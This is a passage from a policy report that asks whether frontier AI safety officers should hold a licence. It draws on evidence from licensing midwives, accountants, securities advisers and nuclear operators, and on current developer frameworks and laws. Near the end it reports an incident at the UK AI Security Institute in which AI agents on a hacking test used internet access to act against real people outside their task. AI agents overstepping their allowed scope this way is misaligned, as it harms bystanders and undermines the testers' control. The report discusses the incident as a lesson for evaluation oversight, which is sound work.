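The measured outcomes also differ, which is the most serious problem for the contrast. Nobody has reported whether the Indian firms shared their higher profits with their weavers. The point estimates suggest that employment at the firms that received help fell by nearly a quarter relative to the others, although the sample is too small to be sure that it fell at all. Factory training might therefore have reduced the labour share as well. Acemoglu and colleagues did not observe which management practices the executives they studied introduced, and they suggest measuring both the practices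 and how firms share profits with workers.

The consultants in the Indian trial had studied at leading Indian business and engineering schools, and most had worked with American or European multinationals. Their education may have helped them recognise what was wrong in a weaving shed and explain how to fix it, but the plant managers they taught did not need a degree to benefit.

That last point is the best supported. Firms in India improved because they adopted specific practices, and an outsider could check whether they were still following them. A regulator could make similar checks at an AI developer, such as whether someone independent had repeated a sample of the safety tests, regardless of the safety officer's qualifications. It would be harder to find out whether the practice worked, because careless sign-offs, unlike faults in cloth, don't show up within months.

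## What have licences and personal sign-off done in occupations that required them?

The law has never required managers to hold an MBA, so the degree's history can't show what happens when a credential becomes compulsory. Other occupations have gone through that change, and a few have records good enough to compare results before and after.

Licensed workers earn 11% to 18% more than unlicensed ones, according to estimates cited in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020). The benefit to the public is less clear. Licensing can push out the least competent people and give the rest a reason to train. It can also make the service scarce and expensive, so that some customers turn to something worse, and it can protect existing licence holders from competition.

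Either effect could be larger. Suppose eight careful midwives and two careless ones each attend 100 births a year. Careful midwives lose 5 mothers in every 1,000 and careless ones lose 15, so seven mothers die each year. If a licence removes the two careless midwives and the others take on their patients, deaths fall to five. But if those 200 mothers turn to untrained neighbours, who lose 20 in every 1,000, deaths rise to eight.

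Only licensed safety officers could legally sign off on a model, so if there were too few of them, developers would have to wait, or each officer would approve more models and spend less time on each.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

Early American midwifery is an unusually good case for measuring the effect of licences. Most women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife, so a mother's survival depended heavily on that person's work, and midwives were unregulated before the first licensing laws. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require midwives to have a licence. Anderson and colleagues compared maternal deaths before and after each state's law, allowing for national trends and lasting differences between states.

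Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, when about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if licensing reduced deaths only among their patients, those deaths fell by about 18%.

Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth didn't fall, though they should have if better hygiene in general had produced the pattern. Maternal deaths also had not begun to fall before the laws took effect.

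The requirements varied greatly. The table converts the estimates for 18 states into percentages.

| What the state required | Number of states | Fall in maternal deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer | 8 | About 5% |
| An examination | 5 | About 5% |
| Graduation from a school of midwifery | 5 | About 13% |

The differences between the rows could be due to chance, even though the figure for graduation looks impressive. It is more surprising that so little instruction did any good. In Mississippi, officials held no examination and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and "reputation for calling a doctor" in difficult cases. Wisconsin was among the more demanding states, yet one surviving examination had only 12 questions, including "What are the symptoms of kidney trouble in a pregnant woman?"

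Much of the teaching covered what midwives must not do. Several states barred them from using forceps or giving drugs, and instructors taught them to keep clean and to recognise when they needed a doctor. Deaths from childbed fever, an infection that dirty hands could spread, fell by about 8%, and deaths from other causes by about 7%. This suggests that both cleanliness and calling a doctor saved lives.

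Enforcement probably mattered as well. Officials applied the laws more strictly in cities, where maternal deaths fell by about 9%. The estimated fall in rural areas was under 4% and too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The licence doesn't seem to have caused a shortage. The number of professional midwives may even have risen slightly, although census-takers missed most of the untrained women who helped their neighbours. A few professionals could replace many untrained midwives, because licensed midwives in New York City attended about 28 births a year each, while an untrained midwife typically attended one or two.

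Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwives. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies at the time found that more mothers died under doctors than under trained midwives. A profession's self-interest is a good reason to examine its proposals closely, but these laws still saved lives. AI developers might also support a licence for selfish reasons, such as to burden smaller rivals, and we couldn't tell from their motives whether it would work.

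### An extra year for accountants

The midwifery laws introduced a new requirement, whereas the American accounting profession raised one that was already demanding. Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may audit a public company's accounts. To qualify, they used to need 120 semester hours of college, or about four years, and a pass in a national examination. Florida raised the minimum to 150 hours in 1983, and every other American jurisdiction eventually followed.

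*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) used the different starting dates to measure the rule's effect, and found that it reduced the number of people taking the examination for the first time by 15%. The profession lost some candidates who would have failed every section and some who would have passed every section at the first attempt. An extra year of study costs able people more because they can earn more elsewhere.

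Barrios tested whether the extra year made better accountants by following the careers of more than 23,000 CPAs in 11 states through their online résumés. Those who had qualified under the new rule were promoted no faster, stayed with their employers no longer, and were no more likely to remain in public accounting. Their job descriptions showed no sign of better writing.

Barrios could have missed an improvement in how carefully people checked accounts, because promotion doesn't directly measure audit quality and people choose what to put on a résumé. His measures can detect some differences, since he found that accountants with master's degrees won promotion sooner. He also reports that, at the state level, faster promotion goes with better audits.

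The rule let candidates choose most of what they studied. A student could fill the 30 hours with a master's degree in accounting or with unrelated courses outside any degree. Proponents had promised better audits, but they had specified a number of hours of education, which didn't have to relate to auditing.

Established accountants also had little to lose from the requirement, which would apply to new members. In 1988, 84% of the voting members of the profession's national institute backed it. In *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, Sutherland (2023) found that entry under the requirement declined 13% more among minority candidates than among others. Evidence on parents' income and financial aid suggests that money was part of the reason.

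Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants* reports that at least half of states are now creating routes to the accounting licence that require less education and let experience replace some of the college credits. A regulator that required every safety officer to have a master's degree might lose some of the people it most wanted and then have to loosen its requirement too.

### A securities exam with less ethics in it

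In 2010, the share of marks for rules and ethics in the qualification examination for American investment advisers fell from 80% to 50%. Technical subjects, such as financial ratios and capital markets, made up the difference. Advisers had to pass an examination both before and after the change, so it can be used to test whether an examination's content matters.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared investment advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the qualifying examination. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more rules and ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. If 40 in every 1,000 advisers who passed the newer version committed misconduct, about 30 in every 1,000 who passed the older one would.

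*Can ethics be taught?* covered nearly 1.2 million people at American securities firms between 2007 and 2017, according to the university's summary (Roddel, 2019). The difference in misconduct extended to fraud and theft, which people know are wrong without studying a textbook. Kowaleski and colleagues therefore think the examination affected what people considered acceptable as well as their knowledge of the rules.

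It did little or nothing for people who had already committed misconduct or had worked in the industry for several years. The same may be true in AI, where many of the first safety officers would be experienced staff who had formed their habits before any examination existed. It may work better on the people they go on to train.

Advisers who had studied more ethics were also more likely to leave a firm caught up in a scandal, and their departures predicted future scandals. A firm that loses its most scrupulous employees may behave worse. But a regulator could treat such departures as a warning sign and ask why licensed officers keep leaving a particular developer.

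### What the useful requirements had in common

The midwives' instructors and the securities examiners concentrated on conduct that could directly harm a patient or client. Midwives learned to wash their hands, and advisers learned which payments they had to disclose. The accountants' rule was meant to improve general quality, and it added time in college, much of it spent on subjects the students chose.

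Three studies are too few to prove that this was the reason. Researchers measured deaths in one study, misconduct in another and promotions in the third, and promotions are the least direct measure of harm to the public. The starting points also differed, since midwives had faced no requirement, while accountants already needed four years of college and a pass in a hard examination, leaving less room for improvement.

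Other research is consistent with that second explanation. Anderson and colleagues cite a comparison of American air force recruits. Those from the states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than the others, although basic dental work cost more in those states. Every state licensed its dentists, so the comparison was only between stricter and looser licensing. The securities examination is an exception, because changing an existing requirement made a difference without anyone having to study for longer.

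Frontier AI has no licensing requirement yet, as midwifery once had none, so a first requirement might do more good than later additions to it. That requirement would need to cover the mistakes that lead to dangerous approvals, and an extra degree would be a poor substitute for this.

### Three ways to answer for a complex system

Midwives and advisers mostly answer for their own work with one person at a time, whereas a safety officer would sign for a system that hundreds of people had built. American nuclear plants, listed companies and British financial firms have all given named individuals similar responsibility.

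| | American reactor operators | Executives who certify accounts in the United States | Senior managers in British finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges fitness | A federal regulator, by examination | The company's board | A regulator, on the firm's application |
| What the person answers for | Operating the controls of a particular plant | The company's quarterly and annual reports | A defined part of the business |
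| Main penalty | Loss of the licence | Up to 20 years in prison | A fine or a ban |

### Reactor operators

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work the controls of American power reactors and the senior operators who direct them. A candidate takes a written examination and then an operating test, part of it on a simulator of the plant's control room. The plant's owner may draft the examination, but the NRC must approve it, and its examiners conduct the operating test.

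Licensed reactor operators retrain continuously and must pass an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. The licence lasts six years, covers only the plant for which the NRC issued it, and ends when the holder leaves the company.

That is very different from the credential Thomas wants safety officers to carry between employers, and closer to Mintzberg's view that a manager's skill depends on knowing the particular business. A sensible compromise for AI might be a general licence plus a test on each developer's own models and procedures.

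The law requires reactor operators to hold a licence to work the controls. They sign logs and test records, but not a declaration that the reactor is safe. A mistake at the controls can show up on the instruments within minutes, much sooner than a careless sign-off on an AI model would come to light.

The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania already held licences when part of the reactor core melted in March 1979. They cut back the emergency cooling water because their instruments led them to believe the reactor had too much. A presidential commission found their training greatly deficient. The simulator they had practised on could not reproduce the accident.

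In 1982 Congress told the NRC to write rules for simulator training and for retesting operators. The industry's record later improved, but plants also redesigned their control rooms, rewrote their emergency procedures and set up their own inspection body. Every American power reactor has licensed operators, so there is no unlicensed group to compare them with. The accident does show that people can pass an official examination and still be unprepared for an emergency the examiners did not anticipate.

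Skilled operators can still be careless. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators, all of whom had passed their tests, had been sleeping on duty. The agency later proposed fining individual operators as well as the company.

### Executives who certify accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, known as internal controls, and state that they have evaluated them.

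Nobody examines these executives before they sign, and the law relies on fear of punishment. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the false certification is wilful.

Both penalties depend on proving what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, and they testified against him. His lawyers said his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

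A juror could reasonably want strong proof before sending somebody to prison, so a criminal penalty mainly threatens liars, and a chief executive who never asked an awkward question may be fairly safe. Many executives protect themselves further by having subordinates sign similar statements about their own departments. This may uncover a problem if someone refuses to sign, or it may just produce more signatures.

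It is difficult to tell how much fraud the certificates have prevented. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and made companies report on their internal controls, and it covered listed companies as a group. A fall in false accounts after 2002 could have come from any of these changes, or from the publicity around the scandals.

### Senior managers in Britain

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and had extended it to most regulated financial firms by 2021. A firm needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), or both before it appoints someone to a senior management role. A statement of responsibilities records what each senior manager is accountable for, so that they can't shift the blame to someone else after a failure.

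Some staff below that level, such as people who deal with clients, could still do serious harm. The firm decides every year whether they are fit for the job and issues a certificate. The term "certificate" is misleading, because no independent body tests the holder.

A senior manager can be fined or banned for failing to take reasonable steps, even without having lied to anyone. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the system.

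Abarca's case is the closest parallel to AI sign-off in any of the three regimes. He had to judge whether a complicated system was ready for release, and he depended on reports from the people who had built it. The PRA did not have to prove that he knew the system would fail.

The government is now cutting back the regime and plans to take the certificates out of the legislation, according to *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the Treasury's response to a consultation. Firms with large staffs complained about repeating thousands of assessments every year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what they had already recorded elsewhere.

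A few respondents said the certificates maintain a sense of personal responsibility among staff below the top. Most of the named respondents were financial firms or their trade associations, which bear the cost. The Treasury reports their opinions but does not compare misconduct in similar firms with and without certificates. Still, it is plausible that an employer who certifies its own staff every year will rarely refuse to issue a certificate.

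The first changes, in April 2026, removed overlapping certificates, which according to the FCA (2026) would reduce certified roles by about 15%. In October the regulators proposed much larger cuts to certification. *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FCA expects its proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of their spending on complying with the regime. Firms would still have to check that their staff were competent.

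For some senior roles, a firm would vet the candidate itself and then notify the regulator, instead of waiting for approval. The FCA acknowledges that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent trouble, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* share that worry. The regulators hope to introduce the changes in the second half of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary bill. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, an insurance trade body, wants them sooner.

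The reforms keep the most senior people personally accountable and remove most of the paperwork for those below them. An AI regulator could avoid some of that paperwork from the start, since a dozen developers would need far fewer than 139,000 certificates. It could also examine each officer itself instead of leaving the judgement to the employer.

### Testing people and punishing them

The securities study comes closest to isolating the effect of an examination. Its two groups of advisers worked for the same employers and faced the same penalties, so the difference in misconduct probably came from what they had studied. The midwifery laws combined teaching with punishment for practising without a licence, and the stronger results in cities suggest that the teaching worked better where officials enforced the law.

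There is no comparable evidence for personal liability. Britain introduced its regime in stages, starting with banks, but banks differ too much from the small investment firms covered later for a simple comparison.

Liability, unlike an examination, could still give a competent person a reason to be careful when the employer is in a hurry. Its strength depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an officer would earn a $200,000 bonus for approving a model on time. If a careless approval has a 1% chance of causing visible harm, and the regulator can prove fault half the time, a $1 million fine costs the officer $5,000 on average, and a $10 million fine costs $50,000. Officers may fear prison or disgrace more than these averages would justify, but the threat is still weak when failures are rare and hard to trace.

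Heavy liability can also drive away the people a regulator wants. Firms told the Treasury that Britain's rules on individual accountability deterred foreign candidates for senior posts, especially Americans. A safety officer with good job offers elsewhere might likewise refuse to sign for a system that nobody fully understands.

The NRC tests operators on simulated accidents, and the PRA could fault Abarca for the assurances he had failed to obtain. An AI regulator could combine the two approaches by testing officers on simulated cases, then inspecting a sample of their real approvals to see whether they had read the full results and followed up the worrying ones. Inspecting one approval in five would raise a careless officer's chance of discovery from 1% to 20%, without anyone having to be harmed first.

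## Who signs off on frontier AI now, and what would current proposals require?

Nobody needs a licence to approve the release of a frontier model. Each developer decides who gives the approval. The leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describe their arrangements in a safety framework, a public document on how they handle the most serious risks. None of these three requires the person who makes the final decision to hold a particular degree, certificate or licence.

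### Who decides at the developers

Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its experts assess the dangers of its models and write a Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in the evidence and weaknesses in the methods. The two then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models already posing similar dangers, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

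Anthropic first promised to appoint such an officer in the original 2023 version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This arrangement is the closest of the three companies' to what Thomas has in mind, because a named employee must approve the decision. But besides judging evaluations, the officer is also responsible for checking major contracts against the policy, making sure safety work has enough resources, and interpreting unclear wording in the policy.

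Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of specialists recommends the safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a major release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach that threshold. OpenAI was therefore judging its most dangerous model so far under a framework it had already decided to rewrite.

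OpenAI also wants written justification at an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is an organised, evidence-backed argument about how large the risks are. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A safety case would give a safety officer a specific document to sign, and the officer would have to sign it while the model was still in training.

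When a model reaches one of the warning levels in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with the danger.

A licence for safety officers would be easier to apply at some of these companies than at others. Anthropic already has an obvious candidate. At OpenAI, a licensed member of the advisory group could sign a statement that an evaluation was sound, but the leadership could still reject the group's recommendation. If the law required a licence from whoever approves the release, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI would have to sit the examination or hand the decision to someone else. Google DeepMind's councils would have to choose one member to sign.

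Anthropic's policy lists requirements for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports, but has no similar list for the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves them. Reviewers must have significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and should know how such tests can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic says the trust has also had to approve its choice of reviewers since April 2026.

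A reasonable explanation for this is that the company has seen its own officer at work and knows much less about an outsider. But the public has seen neither at work, and a credential would be most useful to people in that position. The external reviews can't yet substitute for one, because Anthropic must arrange them only in limited circumstances, such as when it has heavily redacted a report on a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic calls the reviews an experiment and points out that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them.

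### What California and Europe require of individuals

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and gives the government ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

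SB 53 sets no test of competence for the people who carry out these duties, and its fines, of up to $1 million per violation, fall on the company. The law does single out employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents for protection, and an employer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. California has therefore given something like a legal status to the people Thomas would license.

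The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who should be responsible. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Signatories to its safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring the most serious risks, and for checking that the whole process works. They must also give those people enough staff, money and information. OpenAI (2026), a framework published in May, explains how the company's existing practices meet both this code and the Californian law.

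The code resembles Britain's rules for senior managers in finance, but a developer can appoint whomever it considers suitable without a regulator's approval, and the AI Act's penalties apply to the company rather than to individuals.

The AI Act does require competence from some individuals, but they work for organisations that use AI. A company that uses a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". The company itself judges whether they qualify, as British financial firms do when they certify their own staff. Overseeing one system in one workplace is also more like a reactor operator's job than a safety officer's. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duty for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well employers choose these people.

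### An American bill that would license organisations

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than any of these rules in requiring outsiders to check developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill went to committee. If Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

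The requirements increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, so a company that had spent $12 billion but had only $4 billion in revenue would count as large. Large developers would need an annual audit. Very large developers would also need continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that the government licenses to assess how a developer handles risk.

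| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's precautions good enough? |
| Who does the work | An independent auditor, without a licence | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Who signs | The lead auditor | The lead assessment partner |
| What the signature certifies | The results of the audit | The report is accurate and complete, the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and it followed the rules |

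Neither signer would need a personal credential, and the bill has no examination, register or licence for individuals. An auditing firm must have experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but the lead auditor who signs would not have to be one of them.

The bill is stricter about IVOs. An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan that includes the technical qualifications of the staff who would carry out its assessments. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every part of the plan adequate, but the bill doesn't define an adequate qualification. The government would judge the staff's qualifications only as part of this application. Once the IVO has its licence, its lead partner certifies that their own organisation was qualified to do each assessment.

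After the IVO delivers its report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. Within another seven days, the partner must sign an opinion on whether those actions are adequate, which is the partner's most important signature. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which covers events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The partner would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against risks such as a small chance of an epidemic, and the bill provides no method for doing so.

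No one would have to sign before a release, and the lead partner could warn about a model but not block it. The developer would publish a report on a new model by the time of its release, but the IVO's regular reports could be up to six months apart, so a model might come out the week after one. The IVO would have to send a further report within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer held, and the government could order a fresh assessment at any time. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

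An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rule would give IVOs a good reason to report problems. It might also encourage them to list many minor warnings, because an IVO that mentioned everything would be less likely to lose its licence than one that reported only the most serious problems.

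The person who signs would risk much less. The bill forbids an IVO to mislead knowingly, but its fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers. Victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A partner who lied in a report could still be prosecuted under the general law against false statements to the federal government. The bill's only prison sentence, of up to ten years, is for wilfully defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, so it wouldn't apply to a partner who had approved that model after reviewing the evidence carelessly.

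Much of this design comes from financial auditing, including the independent firm, the ban on financial interests in the client and the partner's signature. The main thing it leaves out is the accountant's personal licence. That is understandable, because American accountants had licences long before Congress required public companies to be audited, while nobody licenses AI assessors. The bill still refers repeatedly to an IVO's "professional judgment", although no profession exists yet to set a standard for it.

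The Under Secretary could partly fill this gap by regulation. If IVOs kept submitting staff qualifications for approval, officials would want a quick way to compare them and might begin to treat a recognised certificate as sufficient. The certificate could then become a requirement in practice for working at an IVO, as the MBA did for many jobs in consulting and banking.

The bill would also bar states from placing new obligations on developers over outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States would probably be unable to require developers to use licensed outside auditors. It is less clear whether they could require a licence for a developer's own safety officers, because the section on assessments concerns outside checks.

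### Proposals to license people

Thomas mentions the licence in one sentence of a much longer plan, saying only that safety officers "could be required" to hold it. The officers would also form a cross-company committee that could warn the SRO's board directly about new dangers. The SRO would discipline companies by requiring extra tests for a borderline model or monitoring a repeat offender more closely, but Thomas doesn't describe an examination for officers or a penalty for one who signs off carelessly.

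He models the committee on one at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces rules for the power grid. NERC would have been a useful model for the licence too. It tests the operators who control the high-voltage grid, and companies must fill those control-room posts with people it has certified. A self-regulatory body can therefore run a compulsory credential for a small technical occupation. As with reactor operators, though, a grid operator's mistake can quickly become obvious.

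Sharma's licence for AI engineers would have more serious consequences, because a professional body would set their standards and people harmed by substandard work could sue them for malpractice. The table compares the two licences with the nearest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act.

| | Thomas | Sharma | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the licence | Safety officers at developers | AI engineers | Verification organisations |
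| Who issues it | An SRO | A professional body | The Commerce Department |
| What it permits | Signing off on certain evaluations | Building commercial AI products | Assessing very large developers |
| Main penalty for an individual | Not specified | Malpractice claims and professional discipline | None specific to a bad assessment |

Losing a licence could hurt an officer even without a fine, because they couldn't sign for any developer, whereas an officer who is only dismissed can apply to another one. The harm would depend on what other work they could do. Under Thomas's plan, a former safety officer could presumably return to engineering, which wouldn't need a licence, and he puts a high-quality AI engineer's pay at around $1 million a year. Under Sharma's plan, the same person couldn't build AI products at all.

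To apply Sharma's stronger penalty, a law would have to specify who is building AI, which is hard because many programmers connect a finished model to their own software and sell the result. A similar problem defeated a licence for managers. Thomas's licence largely avoids it. A 2023 suggestion that the law create the role of "AI Architect" would also require a definition of what only an AI Architect could do.

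Britain has focused on people who check AI systems for others, work known as AI assurance. In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, studied whether these people should form a profession. The British government's roadmap for AI assurance, published the same year, starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills needed. Certification or registration of individuals is a possible later step.

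That sequence is more cautious than the one American business schools followed, but it may be slow. Developers are releasing models now, and a government that waits for a complete description of the skills will keep relying on signatures from people nobody outside the company has examined.

### Where a credential could start

A personal credential would most likely come from an industry standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026, according to Thomas. AI companies would fund it and the federal government would supervise it, as with FINRA in finance. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running by the end of the year. Google had published a similar plan in June, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another inside the administration.

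All three plans are mainly about testing models. But a body that sets a test for biological danger also has to decide who may run it and who may declare that a model has passed. It could leave those decisions to each company, approve whole teams, or examine individuals. Only examining individuals would show whether the person signing understood the test, but it would also be the most work, because the body would need to write questions, keep them secret and replace them as the technology changed.

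The credential would probably begin as a voluntary certification. Thomas thinks that only legislation could make membership of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) compulsory and its rules binding. He suggests that until then the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and that federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed the agreement's standards. Developers might then have to use certified officers, but only if they wanted government contracts.

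Another possible starting point is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes five principles for American legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits, and two kinds of limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators voluntarily. Amodei adds that the recent White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

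None of Amodei's five principles would require individuals to hold a credential. But if a law gave outsiders a right to work inside companies, someone would have to choose them. Developers would reasonably want proof that a stranger with access to their secrets was competent and trustworthy. The public would want to stop developers from admitting only people who were easy to please. A credential could help with both if developers did not control the body that issued it. But it could also keep out capable critics if the exam favored people who had worked at a large developer, since few others would have seen the methods used there.

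### What an existing certificate tests

People can already earn certificates in AI governance. One of the best known is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) from the IAPP, an association that began with privacy specialists. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam and don't need previous experience. The exam covers how AI works and what harm it can do, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how an organisation should govern its development and use. Holders must continue their education to keep the certificate.

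That range suits a company lawyer or compliance manager, who may need to know whether a planned product counts as high-risk in Europe, but not someone who signs off on a frontier model. A safety officer has to decide, for example, whether a model failed a test of biological knowledge because it lacked the knowledge or because the testers asked their questions badly, and someone could know the AI Act thoroughly without being able to tell which.

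ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing that is closer to the work of the lead auditor in the FRONTIER Act. Candidates must already hold a recognised auditing qualification, so they have some training in gathering evidence and questioning clients, which the AIGP doesn't require. But auditors usually compare what a company did with what it was supposed to do, which prepares them better for the bill's annual audit than for judging, as an IVO would, whether the precautions were good enough.

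There appears to be no published research on whether holders of either certificate do better work than similar people without one. Organisations that write professional examinations usually ask practitioners which tasks the job involves and base the questions on their answers, which helps keep out irrelevant questions. To find out whether the examination predicts performance, they would also have to compare candidates' scores with the quality of their later work.

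That comparison would be hard to make for safety officers because there would be so few of them. The study of American investment advisers covered nearly 1.2 million people, but if a dozen developers each had five licensed officers, there would be only 60. Suppose half of them had passed a better version of the examination, and that this cut the share who made a serious mistake from 20% to 10%. Researchers would expect six officers to make a serious mistake in one group and three in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would learn more by checking many decisions from each officer, which they could do only if the regulator kept the examination scores and inspected the approvals from the start.

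## Is there enough settled knowledge to examine a safety officer on?

Richard Barker's second objection to licensing managers was that nobody agreed on what a manager must know. A safety officer's work is much narrower, because most of it is checking other people's tests and arguments. Examiners could already write fair questions on at least five subjects. The table separates skills that should stay useful from knowledge tied to the current models.

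| Subject | A skill that should last | Knowledge that will date |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation design | Noticing that testers gave a model fewer tools than its users will have | Which biology tests the newest models still fail |
| Statistics | Working out what a test with no failures can rule out | The latest estimates of a model's abilities |
| Security | Limiting what a model can reach during a dangerous test | The known weaknesses of one test environment |
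| Incident response | Deciding when to stop a test and whom to tell | The reporting deadlines in current law |
| Safety cases | Finding a claim that the evidence doesn't support | Which arguments still work for the newest models |

Statistics is the most settled of the five. Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300, so the result barely rules out a failure rate of 1%. If users sent a million dangerous requests a year, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers. A candidate who reported the failure rate as zero should fail, whichever model the question was about.

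Security and incident response are much newer subjects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported an incident in August 2026. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took action against real people, which was not part of their task. The testers had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened the limits on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

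An examiner could give candidates a similar test plan and ask what might go wrong. The answers look obvious now, but a specialist institute with three years' experience adopted these precautions only after the incident.

### Reading a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the level of safety claimed, the argument explains why the system meets it, the evidence supports the argument, and the scope sets the conditions under which it holds.

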